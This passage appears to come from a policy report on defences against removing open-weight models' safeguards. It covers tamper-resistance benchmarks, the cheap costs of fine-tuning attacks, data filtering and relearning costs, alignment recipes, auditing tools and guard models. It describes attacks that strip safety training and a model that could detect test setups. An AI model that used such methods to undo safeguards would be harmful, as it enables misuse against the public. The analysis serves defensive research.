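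Small changes to the test, such as rewording the prompt around each question, also affected the results. This suggests that a model can score low on knowledge it still has. Qi and colleagues say the methods may still make attacks harder, but they want developers to make narrower claims, as makers of household safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

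The gap between claims and independent results extends well beyond these two methods. Casper and colleagues note that researchers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In tests by other teams, the best methods lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. One reason is that developers usually train a defence against a narrow range of attacks, so it may fail against others.

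Even thousands of steps would not cost an attacker much. Suppose each step uses 64 examples of 500 tokens and the model has 8 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, 5,000 steps take 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.6 × 10⁸), or about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. On the data-centre chip assumed earlier, at $2 an hour, this costs about $11. An attack of 500 steps costs about $1. The longer attack would use 1/225,000 of the computation needed to pretrain a model of that size on 36 trillion tokens. Casper and colleagues also think that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they suggest that good training data could be harder to get.

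### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Because researchers had tested their defences in different ways, Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test models against the same attacks. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters each, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. They used nine kinds of tampering, of which two were harmless fine-tuning, six were malicious fine-tuning, and one disturbed the model's internal calculations without changing its weights.

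For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Without this limit, they would have counted some badly damaged models as dangerous. One version of Qwen3-8B complied with harmful requests, but its general score had fallen from 59% to 18%, so its answers might have been of little use.

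Even with the limit, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 for every model. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Two of the defended versions did slightly better than the original Llama model in some respects:

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmfulness after the worst attack | Average after harmless fine-tuning | General ability before tampering |
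|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | – | 0.18 |

TAR offered some protection against the worst attack, but the model lost more than half of its general ability before anyone attacked it, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format. CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful and harmless material differently, did almost nothing against malicious tampering. But it reduced the harm from benign fine-tuning by about a quarter, with no measurable loss of ability. This is one result on one model, but a safe default needs this kind of improvement most.

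Hossain and colleagues also themselves applied seven defences, including TAR and CRL, to three models. None withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. With four of the seven, average harmfulness after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the undefended model's score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability, and the models' harmfulness still reached at least 0.70.

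The defences did better against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and a dataset that was only 2% harmful. With settings tuned for this attack, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. A version of TAR reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Hossain and colleagues designed this as a weak malicious attack, but a careless company could do something similar by accident if its training data contained a few bad examples. A defence that fails against a determined attacker could therefore still protect that company's customers.

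Larger models were just as vulnerable in a smaller set of tests. After one kind of malicious fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions. The leading open models are many times larger than these and take more hardware to alter, but these results give no reason to think that size alone protects a model's safeguards.

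### Newer defences

Researchers have kept proposing new defences since these tests. One of the more promising is PATCHER, from a team mostly at Tsinghua University, who describe it in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). TAR simulates a new attack for every update of the weights, which makes long attacks too expensive to include. PATCHER simulates one long attack, records how far it moved the weights, and reuses that shift δ for many updates. In each update it minimises

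α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is low when the model responds safely to harmful prompts. The first part concerns the model after the attack and the second part the model as released, and α sets the balance between them.

The team tested PATCHER mainly on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. These figures show how often the model complied with one set of harmful requests after attacks that used three different datasets:

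| Defence | Attack dataset A | Attack dataset B | Attack dataset C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

The main reported result is that PATCHER reduces successful attacks by 53% to 68% compared with the next-best method, but those numbers all come from dataset A. With dataset C, the reduction on this set of requests was only 6%. An attacker can choose the dataset, so the last column is the best guide to deliberate misuse. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all three columns, perhaps partly because rival researchers had less reason to tune it well.

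Other proposals take different approaches. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to stop a released model from acquiring a chosen ability through later training, while keeping its normal usefulness. *Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes deceiving people who remove a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues discuss a related idea, teaching a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures, but warn that these beliefs don't yet generalise reliably and can affect what the model says about other subjects.

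Independent testers do not seem to have published results on these newer defences yet. TAR's early results also looked strong, which is a reason for caution, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) is another.

A defence could also resist every kind of fine-tuning and still leave the model open to misuse. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own hardware may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this argument well, since it went from almost never helping with attacks to almost always helping when testers manipulated it. Making its safeguards harder to train away would achieve little until Moonshot fixed that weakness.

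### What partial resistance is worth

Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them sufficiently burdensome. This protects less against deliberate misuse than it seems to, because only one person has to do the work. If removing a safeguard cost $10,000 and the person who did it published the result, 10,000 others could download the altered model for free, and the cost of removal would average about $1 per user. Many people would get an altered model this way, since thousands are already in circulation.

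Making safeguards slow to remove may be more valuable than making them expensive to remove. If skilled people needed three months to remove them from each new model, the altered versions would usually be a generation or two behind the open frontier at the current pace of releases, and anyone who wanted the best abilities without safeguards would have to wait. But if attackers could reuse a method that worked on the previous model, they might need only a few days.

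Ordinary users aren't trying to remove safeguards, so a partially resistant defence only has to withstand the side effects of their own training. The model must also still be able to learn new things, or they will choose another that is easier to adapt. The PATCHER team reports that its models could still learn harmless tasks after the defence was applied, which is encouraging, although the team ran those tests itself.

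A developer can also offer ordinary users protections that wouldn't stop attackers. Hossain and colleagues describe defences that work during fine-tuning, for example by mixing safety examples into the data, and others that repair a model afterwards. They left these out of their tests because the developer of an open-weight model can't make anyone use them. But a company fine-tuning a chatbot would presumably want to avoid weakening its safeguards by accident. If the developer published a fine-tuning tool that had these protections on by default and was as easy to use as the alternatives, many companies would probably keep them on. This could be a cheaper and more effective way to prevent accidents than trying to build a model whose safeguards nobody can weaken.

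### What would count as durable

Independent testers could test whether a safeguard survives ordinary use by fine-tuning the model for a few hundred realistic purposes, such as translation, customer service and coding, with the settings companies actually use. If 300 such versions all stayed close to the original on refusals, hijacking and cheating, the testers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar versions would lose their safeguards (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The sample would have to include compressed models and models that other people had merged with different models, because many users run those. Researchers could do this now, and a good result would considerably strengthen the case for a safe default.

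The standard for deliberate removal has to be much higher. A skilled outside team would need to know how the defence works, choose its own attacks, repeat them, and report its most successful attack rather than the average. It would also have to try forms of tampering other than fine-tuning, and test a model nearly as capable as the best open models rather than one with 8 billion parameters. The safeguard would pass if the team couldn't produce a version more dangerous than existing open models.

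A reasonable minimum for the team's budget might be 1% of the computation used in pretraining, which is still far less than an attacker would need to train a similar model from scratch. For the model in the earlier calculation, that is about 11 million steps, or 2,250 times as many as in the strongest claim for TAR. No defence that independent testers have examined has withstood close to that much training.

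A mathematical proof that no attack below a given budget could succeed would be better than any number of tests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes early work towards such guarantees but says nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier-size model. Developers would also still need to run tests after showing that a model no longer contains the dangerous information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this point in its title, and someone with the right training data could in any case try to teach the model the information again.

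## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Getting a model to use knowledge it already has takes less work than teaching it something new. If the developer kept the relevant facts out of the pretraining data, someone who undoes the refusal training gets only a guess. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained small models without medical text and then asked them about health. One answered that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria".

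Researchers call this approach data filtering. It could make a free model harder to misuse without making it refuse more often, since most people never ask for the facts it lacks. That depends on whether developers can remove dangerous knowledge without losing related useful knowledge, and on how easily someone else can put it back.

### How a filter works

The best-known test is O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tried to produce language models that know ordinary biology but not the parts closest to biological weapons. Nobody can read the hundreds of millions of documents in a modern training set, so the researchers built a pipeline:

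1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training set without further checks. About 92% of documents passed this way.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to contain dangerous knowledge. Its training examples included harmless biology, so that it would learn the difference.
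3. Documents above a chosen probability are dropped, and documents that the blocklist caught but the classifier approved take their place. This keeps the amount of science in the data roughly constant.
4. The developer pretrains a new model from scratch on the result.

The blocklist is crude, but it saves computation by limiting the classifier to about 8% of the documents. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model, and might have used close to 10% if it had read every document.

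O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the main part of pretraining, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist caught, 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier only in one version of the final training phase, where it cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the classifier could catch 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

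### What the filtered models could and couldn't do

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data and found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about topics related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% without that knowledge by always picking the longest answer, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version that doesn't show the model the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

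Next the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on hazardous-biology papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Another result may matter more for a safe default. After fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models had learned nothing hazardous, while circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working. A company that adapts a filtered model for customer service is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

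The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking helped here, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. That is a fair reply for simple facts, but it is less reassuring when the papers are hard to understand and the model is good at explaining them.

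The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right, and never trained any of them to follow instructions or work as agents.

### Why filtering did less for gpt-oss

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss, a much stronger model, were less encouraging. In a paper whose first two authors also led *Deep Ignorance*, Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows gpt-oss roughly level with the best other open-weight models on most biology tests, so whatever OpenAI filtered out had not left it far behind them.

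Several differences between the two cases could explain this:

- OpenAI may have removed less, or removed the wrong things. Casper and colleagues note that developers' reports often don't say how much data they filtered or how much computing they spent on it, which makes a precise comparison impossible.
- The tests were different. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to do as well as it could on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web while it worked. Browsing supplies missing facts in the prompt, which is exactly where the *Deep Ignorance* models failed.
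- gpt-oss is much larger and can reason at length. It may have worked out some of what the filter removed, or learned it from the few documents that slipped through.

Browsing probably explains much of this. If so, filtering still protects against a user who has only the model, but does much less against one who connects it to a search engine, as most people who build agents do. OpenAI could test this by giving the same questions to filtered and unfiltered versions of one model, with and without browsing.

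Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and stayed below the level OpenAI classes as "High" risk. So the filter's disappointing result didn't make the release dangerous by OpenAI's standards.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Much of the harmless text that a filter removes is in the same document as a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their classifier uses context to decide which tokens to flag, because a word like "virus" means different things in a medical paper and a computer security report. The model then either receives the flagged tokens as input without being trained to predict them, or receives a blank marker in their place.

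They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep the biology next to it. To measure the effect, they compared each filtered model with unfiltered ones. If the filtered model trained with C operations, and an unfiltered model would need only C′ operations to predict medical text equally well, the slowdown is

S = C / C′

For the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, S was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 when tokens were replaced with the marker. These models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology and showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

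The slowdown also grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering a frontier model's training data. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that the filter missed. Small labelling errors already weakened the filter considerably in their experiments. A developer can compensate by removing more text and training a larger model, but the model loses some general ability.

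Token filtering made refusal easier to teach, even though a model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise a question about it. After refusal training, models that had seen the blank markers refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. Models trained on data with whole documents removed refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering therefore seems the better choice for a model that has to win users, since filtering whole documents could cause more over-refusal.

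### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another way to deal with labelling errors is to let the model learn everything but keep the dangerous knowledge in one place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the idea, and Shilov and colleagues improved it. They reserve a small part of the network for the dangerous subject and treat the training text in three ways:

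- Text labelled dangerous changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled safe trains the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off.
- Text that the classifier is unsure about trains the whole network.

At the end of training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Mislabelled text does less damage than in ordinary filtering, because the reserved weights soon handle the dangerous subject better than the rest of the model does, and so absorb most of what the model learns from the unlabelled examples.

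Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model kept more of its other knowledge than filtered models that had lost the same amount of biology, although training it took 6% more computing power. But it was no harder to retrain than a strictly filtered model. Both recovered their biology after 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million for a model that had unlearned biology after pretraining.

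A developer can also withhold several parts of a model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an unusual programming language. One training run could then produce versions with any combination of these modules. A vaccine laboratory might use the virology module on a monitored server while everyone else downloads the model without it.

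These experiments all required training from scratch, which is why the models were so small. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to finished models with 26 to 35 billion parameters. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Jin and colleagues added new experts, trained them on hazardous text while the old ones trained on ordinary text, and then deleted the new ones and cleaned up what remained. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right, where guessing would score 25%:

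| Model | Hazardous biology, original | After removal | After further training | General knowledge, original and final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 82.4 → 78.7 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 85.0 → 82.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 74.3 → 70.5 |

Ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in general knowledge right after removal, although they make up only 15% of the questions. People who use the model for law or history would notice little difference, but medical users might well prefer a different model.

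For the fourth column, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the hazardous experts put back, so that those experts would absorb any dangerous knowledge, and then deleted them again. They present the result as evidence that the removal survives ordinary fine-tuning, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have these experts. The result is encouraging for a developer that wants to keep improving its model before release, but it is weak evidence of what happens when users fine-tune the model themselves.

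### Cybersecurity, honesty and refusal

Biology suits filtering because the most dangerous facts appear in a small part of the literature. Hacking suits it less well, because a defender who patches a flaw and an attacker who exploits it both have to find it and understand how the program fails. Much of that skill comes from ordinary programming, which a model has to learn to be popular. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the unsolved problems of filtering.

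Jin and colleagues reduced Qwen3.5's score on a cybersecurity quiz from 57.6% to 28.2%, and its general knowledge fell by less than two points. On Gemma 4, the same procedure cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, though further training recovered most of the loss. The quiz also tests remembered facts, and an agent that can read code, run it and learn from its errors may find flaws without remembering many. If a developer did remove hacking skill, the model would be no use to a team like Hugging Face's during an attack. Moonshot says it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. That would be important evidence if independent testers confirmed it and found that the model was still as good at fixing insecure code.

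Filtering also does little for general dispositions such as honesty, politeness or willingness to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They suspect that knowledge of a particular virus is precise and comes from few documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without any specific knowledge. A model may even need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

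Image generators show a similar weakness. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that a model still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time in tests, even though a classifier had removed everything unsafe from the web images it was trained on. Fine-tuning on images that four automated judges all rated safe raised the unsafe rate, by about nine percentage points in one case. The filtering didn't measurably reduce image quality, which supports the idea that Stable Diffusion 2.0 suffered from a badly chosen threshold rather than from filtering itself.

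Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data mainly protects against deliberate misuse. It would hardly change the share of accidents that a safe default model prevents, because most ordinary accidents come from a model's dispositions and poor judgement. No particular set of documents makes an agent obey a malicious email or cheat on a task.

### The price of teaching it again

Anyone who can afford to continue training a model can try to teach it what the developer left out. The total price is roughly

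6NTp + D

where N is the number of parameters, T the number of training tokens, p the price of one operation and D the cost of obtaining suitable text. For the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, the computing comes to about $18 at the prices assumed earlier. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put it at about $50, based on how long the original runs took. The attack used 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, far below the 1% suggested above as a minimum standard for durability.

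A larger model isn't necessarily expensive to retrain. With a trillion parameters and the same number of tokens, the computing would cost about $2,500. The cost of the training text, D, is a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think good text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that dangerous material would be harder to collect than the fairly harmless papers they used. If D were $50,000, it would make up 95% of the cost of retraining the trillion-parameter model. Cheaper chips would then barely lower the total, but a leaked dataset, or a stronger model that could write one, would remove most of the cost barrier for everyone.

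Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at AISI, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. The filtered models were worse at predicting how viral proteins behave but about as good with other proteins. However, viral sequences are public, and the researchers used them to restore the lost ability in the largest model for less than $80 of computing. Even fine-tuning on measurements of non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one task, so the reassuring Wikipedia result may not hold when people fine-tune a filtered model on a closely related subject.

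Restoring the ability took more training in larger models, even as a share of the pretraining tokens, but Rathi and Radford found that this share shrank as their language models grew. Nobody knows yet which trend would hold at the frontier. Instead of discarding the withheld text, *DETER* (2026) uses it during pretraining to try to make the subject harder to learn later.

A government or a company with enough chips can avoid filtering by pretraining its own model on unfiltered data. For smaller groups, filtering turns a job that costs a few dollars into a project that needs expertise and rare data. That could stop an impulsive amateur, but a patient group with a biologist might succeed and could then share its model.

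### Evidence that would settle it at frontier scale

Thinking Machines calls separating dangerous from general ability an open research question, and no developer seems to have published a controlled test of it on a model close to the best open ones. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none said precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked. Some developers still do less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection of individual harms to future work.

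A convincing test would start with two versions of a very capable model that differ only in whether they learned the dangerous material. This needn't double the cost. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could pretrain one filtered model, copy it, and train the copy on the withheld text. The unfiltered version would have to be dangerous, because otherwise the test couldn't show whether filtering made the model safer.

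Independent testers would then give both versions realistic tasks, such as planning and troubleshooting laboratory work, with search tools switched on. If novices using the filtered version did no better than novices with only a search engine, while novices using the unfiltered version did much better, the filter would have removed knowledge that matters. Both versions should also do equally well at vaccine design, clinical medicine and ordinary biology, since a filter that ruined the model's abilities in these fields would drive away the users who care most about them.

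Finally, a skilled team would try to restore the missing ability and report the full cost, including the time spent finding data. If the team succeeded for a few hundred dollars, filtering would be only a minor obstacle. If it spent a million dollars and failed, a developer could reasonably release a model that leads in general ability and is years behind in biology. A similar result for hacking would be more surprising, and would be stronger evidence that useful and dangerous abilities can be separated in general.

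## Published alignment methods and guard models, and who uses them

Few companies can afford to train a frontier model twice just to test a safety method, but any developer can use the result if someone publishes it. People who want safe free models can therefore release methods as well as weights. A good published method could also improve competing models, whereas a safe default model helps only the deployments that use it.

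The argument is mostly about cost. Suppose safer model behaviour would save a small developer $300,000 in complaints and lost customers. The developer won't spend $2 million inventing a way to achieve it, but will spend $50,000 copying someone else's, even if it cares no more about safety than before.

An alignment recipe is a published method, with data or code, for training a model to behave safely. A guard model is a separate classifier that checks another model's inputs or outputs. A recipe helps only if other developers train with it, and a guard helps only if the people who run a model install it and leave it on.

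### Karnofsky on what to share

Karnofsky wanted his imaginary company, Magma, to publish what it knew about where misalignment and security holes tend to come from, because even an incautious rival might then change how it trains its models. He also wanted Magma to guard the weights of any powerful but badly aligned model, since a rival that got them could deploy something dangerous without much further work.

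Karnofsky expected knowledge of how to avoid misaligned AI to overlap in many cases with knowledge of how to build powerful AI. He suggested that Magma share such material privately with more cautious labs, though he left open how to decide which labs qualify. A developer that wants to help every small company that trains or adapts an open model can't rely on private sharing. It has to publish its methods, which lets incautious companies use them too.

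### What a full recipe contains

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published some of the most complete recipes. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started with Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained, and released everything they used to turn them into assistants. By their count, none of the 50 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had publicly available data for this stage of training.

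The recipe has four stages:

1. Collect prompts for each skill the model should have, and remove those that overlap with the tests. Safety prompts made up 110,983 of the 939,344 used in the next stage, or about 12%. They include openly harmful requests, attempts to manipulate the model, and harmless requests that look harmful.
2. Train the model to imitate good answers. People wrote some of these, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote many of the rest.
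3. Show the model pairs of answers and train it to prefer the better one.
4. Let the model attempt tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and reward it only for correct answers. Lambert and colleagues named this step reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

In the third stage, the developer maximises the average of

log σ( β log [π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

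In this formula, x is a prompt, y_c the preferred answer and y_r the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability before this stage began. σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. Lambert and colleagues used a variant that adjusts for the length of the answers. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so the model becomes more cautious if the preferred answers are sensible refusals and a better programmer if they are better computer programs. Nothing in the formula is specific to safety, which is why Karnofsky's two kinds of information are so hard to separate here.

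When Lambert and colleagues left the safety examples out of the second stage of training, the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Its average on the eleven other tests was 57.1 with the safety examples and 56.5 without them, so there was no alignment tax on these tests.

The later stages mostly improved performance in areas other than safety. Preference tuning raised the share of chat answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's from 12.4% to 33.5%, and the score on one mathematics test from 31.5 to 42.0. The safety score fell to 87.2 after preference tuning and to 85.5 after RLVR, which was still ten points higher than the score of Meta's own assistant version of the same model. At 405 billion parameters, however, the two versions scored almost the same, at 86.7 and 86.8.

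These safety scores may be somewhat inflated, because they come only from tests that Lambert and colleagues consulted while choosing the data. For every other skill, the researchers also kept a separate set of tests that they didn't look at during development.

Copying the recipe is cheap. The second stage ran for six hours on 32 chips for the smallest model and 50 hours on 64 chips for the 70-billion-parameter one. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $384 and $6,400. If the safety examples used computing in proportion to their number, they accounted for about $45 and $760 of those totals. Ai2 had already paid for the expensive work of building the datasets and running many experiments to find a good mixture.

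Ai2 went further a year later with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which published the entire "model flow", from the pretraining text to the training logs, with copies of the model saved during training. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. The stages after pretraining took roughly nine of those days, which would put their cost at no more than $440,000. A company that starts from an existing base model can skip pretraining, which took the other 47 days.

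Having the pretraining data also lets outsiders do safety research that weights alone don't allow. They can trace a model's reasoning back to the text it learned from, or retrain the model without some of that text to see what changes.

But Olmo 3 also spreads capability. Ettinger and colleagues made reinforcement learning four times faster and published the code. Their model performed nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size after training on a sixth as much text. They also describe other groups doing open research on RLVR, a method for making models better at mathematics and following instructions, by training on top of companies' open-weight models. RLVR may well be the part of Tülu 3 that other developers have copied most.

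Developers can also easily use Ai2's mathematics, programming and instruction-following examples without its safety data, because Ai2 offers those examples as separate downloads.

### Behaviour specifications and auditing tools

Some publications reduce risk without spreading much capability. In January 2026 Anthropic released the current version of its constitution, a document that describes how its Claude models should behave and why, and placed it in the public domain. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, for example by having a model write sample answers and rank them according to the document. Another developer could do the same with its own model. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which anyone may reuse.

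A constitution won't help anyone build a more powerful model. It also comes without the training data and code used to make a model follow it, so a developer that copies the text still has to work out how to do that. Its more immediate use may be for outsiders, who can use it to tell whether a model's behaviour was a mistake or what its developer intended.

Auditing tools such as Petri, which Anthropic published in October 2025, help developers find problems before release. A researcher using Petri describes a situation in a few sentences, such as the model finding evidence of fraud while managing a company's email. An auditor model then plays the users and simulates the software over many turns, while the tested model responds and acts. Another model scores the conversations for deception, flattery, cooperation with harmful requests and other faults.

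This gives a small developer hundreds of test conversations that it would not have written itself. But the scores depend on the judge model's judgment, and the tested model may detect that the situation is artificial, as Kimi K3 almost always did in an independent audit. A malicious user could also run the tool to look for weaknesses in a model someone else released. That risk seems small next to the benefit, because people already find jailbreaks without the tool.

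### How guard models decide

Guard models differ in how they deal with requests that could be innocent or harmful. For example, someone who asks a chatbot, "How do I open a locked front door without the key?" is probably locked out, but could be a burglar.

Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, is a language model trained as a classifier. It takes a list of forbidden categories and the conversation as input, and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" with the category. It might label the question about the door safe, or unsafe as a non-violent crime, but it has no label in between. The operator can edit the list, although the model learned from the categories Meta chose.

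In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team added a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe". Few of the team's 1.19 million labelled examples were clearly borderline, so it used classifiers to find more. It split the examples into halves and trained two classifiers on one half, making one strict and the other lenient by varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Both classifiers then labelled the other half, and the team marked the examples on which they disagreed as controversial. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

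Qwen3Guard might well label the door question controversial. A home-repair website could run the guard in loose mode, which treats controversial requests as safe, while a school could run it in strict mode and block them. The training data also includes pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard doesn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

Another version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, checks each token while the main model is still writing. If an answer about the locked door starts by suggesting a locksmith but moves on to entering a neighbour's house unnoticed, the operator can stop it at that point. A guard that needs the complete answer would either delay the whole answer or act after the user had read it.

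OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, applies a policy that the operator writes in ordinary language, rather than a fixed set of categories. The guard receives the policy along with each request. The home-repair site might write: "Allow advice on opening the user's own locks. Block requests that mention someone else's property or avoiding detection." The guard reasons about whether the question breaks this policy, then gives a decision and an explanation. It would presumably allow the question as asked and block it if the user added that the neighbours were on holiday. The site can change its rules by editing the policy, without retraining the guard. However, a badly written policy will produce bad decisions, and OpenAI cautions that a classifier trained on many thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate.

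### Accuracy, false alarms and cost

Researchers usually score guards with a measure called F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that are really harmful) and recall R (the share of harmful items that the guard flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The Qwen team compared its guards with others on seven English datasets of user requests and seven of model answers. These are the averages, multiplied by 100, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode throughout:

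| Guard model | Parameters | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 85.6 | 83.6 |

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports higher averages because it uses whichever mode did better on each dataset. For the 8-billion-parameter version, it gives an average of 90.0 on requests, but either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard. The lower number is more realistic because an operator has to pick a mode without knowing the correct labels. On model answers, Qwen3Guard's lead doesn't depend on how the mode is chosen.

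The Qwen team ran the comparison itself, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences. The datasets also use different definitions of harm. On one of them, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode, and on another it scored 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. A guard can therefore score low because it makes mistakes or because its developer defined harm differently. Llama Guard, for example, may have lost points for following Meta's rules correctly.

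F1 scores also give an operator little idea of how many false alarms to expect. A guard with 90% precision and 90% recall on a test where half the requests are harmful wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. If one in a thousand real requests is harmful, then out of a million requests the guard would catch 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. It would also flag 99,900 harmless ones, which would look like severe over-refusal to the people who sent them.

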